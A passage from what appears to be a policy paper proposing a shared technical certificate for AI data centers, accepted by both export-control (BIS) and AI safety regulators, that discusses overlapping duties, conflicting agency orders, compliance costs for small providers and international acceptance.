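| Confidential finding | Certificate | The authority, on an intelligence report | Within days, if the law allows it | Officials may punish the provider instead |
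| Confidential finding | Export controls | BIS, on the same report, if the site is abroad | Within a day | No power over the Virginia site |
| Confidential finding | Safety law | The Commerce Secretary, on risk from the model | Within days | The objection is to the owner, not the model |

### One certificate and separate decisions

In a combined design, the export and safety regulators would both accept one technical certificate. The certificate would cover facts that do not depend on who the customer is: the number and location of the chips, who controls them, and how well the site resists theft. Assessors would also check that the usage meters were accurate, that the provider kept customer files in the required form, and that it could close an account when told to.

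BIS would accept the certificate as an answer to the security questions in a license application. The safety regulator would use the certified meters to check a developer's declaration against actual use. The January 2026 rule on selling chips to China is a small precedent. Its Federal Register notice makes easier review of a license application depend partly on testing of the chip's performance by an independent laboratory in the United States, but BIS still decides whether to allow the sale.

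Decisions about customers would stay separate. The provider would continue to approve ordinary customers and refer the suspicious ones. BIS would decide whether the Johor company could serve its Chinese customer, and the safety regulator would decide whether the Texas developer had done enough testing. In Virginia, officials would have to send the provider a written notice stating the charge, under a power that Congress created for the purpose. They could not withhold the certificate because of the secret report.

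The certificate would also give no immunity. A certified provider that illegally rented chips to a company on the Entity List would be as liable as any other, though officials could consider its careful procedures when setting the penalty. If certification gave immunity, a provider that passed an assessment in March would be excused for a reckless decision in June. The provider should still be protected if a customer sues it for obeying a written government order.

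The law would require large American providers to pay for a certificate even though it doesn't protect them. Foreign providers would need another reason to get one, such as a promise from BIS to decide their license applications within 30 days.

### Duplicated duties

Much of the paperwork already overlaps. The 2024 application for data centers had eight main parts. Five concerned the site, its staff, network, information security and suppliers, and a certificate could replace most of those. BIS would still have to examine the other three, which covered customers, dealings with listed companies and export training. Many cloud companies could also reuse evidence from FedRAMP.

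One set of meters could serve both regulators, although their thresholds differ. The provider would record usage once and send each regulator a different extract. BIS would not need model test results, and the safety regulator usually would not need owners' home addresses.

Companies that share a site could also divide the certificate, each holding the part that covers its own work. At Abilene, Crusoe could prove that the building was secure and Oracle that its meters were accurate. A second cloud company moving into the campus would not have to pay for another inspection of the gates. Somebody would still have to test the parts together, since a thief may exploit a weakness that neither company is responsible for.

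### Conflicting orders

Agencies that decide separately can give a provider incompatible instructions. BIS might tell the provider to close an account at its Irish site immediately, while the safety regulator wants the half-trained model for testing. Prosecutors might prefer not to alert the customer. Deleting the account destroys evidence, but the provider may break export law if it keeps the run going.

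A simple rule would settle most such conflicts. An order to stop would override permission to continue, but the provider would save the model and its records unless both regulators agreed to delete them. The FRONTIER Act would put the safety regulator in the Commerce Department, where BIS already is, so the Secretary could resolve a dispute between them within a day. Prosecutors would have to ask for a delay in writing and give an end date. In Megaspeed's case, by contrast, BIS paused its work for the Justice Department and the company kept buying chips.

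The rule would not help if another country's court intervened. A Malaysian judge might order the Johor company to honor its contract after BIS had refused it a license. The company could reduce that risk by including a right to suspend service in the contract, but a company halfway through a three-year deal may have no such clause.

### Cost to small firms

FedRAMP's published averages from 2016 add up to $2.25 million for preparation and assessment, followed by $1 million a year. A provider renting out 3,200 H100s at $2 an hour would earn about $56 million a year. It would spend 4 percent of its first year's revenue on getting the certificate and just under 2 percent a year on keeping it. The provider could afford this, but the expense would be significant, especially if it had large loans.

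A provisional certificate would help the Nebraska start-up more than a discount. The authority could approve the start-up's plans while the start-up waited for its chips, test the meters and network when the chips arrived, and check its customer procedures after three months. The customer could begin work in the meantime. The start-up has only one customer file, so the authority could easily examine it in full.

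Smaller foreign operators could forgo the certificate and apply for ordinary licenses, as data centers could in 2024, but in practice they might have less choice. Under the November rule, a chip seller has to resolve any doubts about a data center's customers, and the easiest way to show that it had tried would be to sell only to certified buyers. Nvidia could thus make the certificate compulsory for an operator with 800 chips, even if no official had decided to require it. To prevent this, BIS would have to state clearly that sellers could accept other evidence.

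### Acceptance by other countries

The 2024 program required foreign governments to vouch for the use of the chips and let American officials inspect private companies on their territory. BIS would also weigh those governments' own export controls when it judged an applicant. The AI Diffusion Rule then put Poland, an EU member and a NATO ally, in a lower tier than Germany. Governments may hesitate to adopt an American certificate if it comes with a ranking of countries.

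A purely technical certificate should be easier to accept. If the United States and Japan agreed on the standard, a Japanese assessor could inspect a site in Osaka and BIS could rely on the result, perhaps after repeating a few inspections. European developers could use the same certificate as evidence that they had met the AI Act's duty to protect a model's physical infrastructure. But technical standards can also become political. EU governments spent years arguing over an EU cloud security certificate, partly about whether American companies should qualify for its highest level.

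Malaysia might accept the security standard and still object to BIS deciding which Chinese companies its data centers can serve. Separating the two would let Malaysia cooperate on the standard without endorsing those decisions. It would also want some assurance that the arrangement would last, since the United States created, rewrote and abolished its previous approval for data centers in just over two years. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule but would take much longer to agree on.
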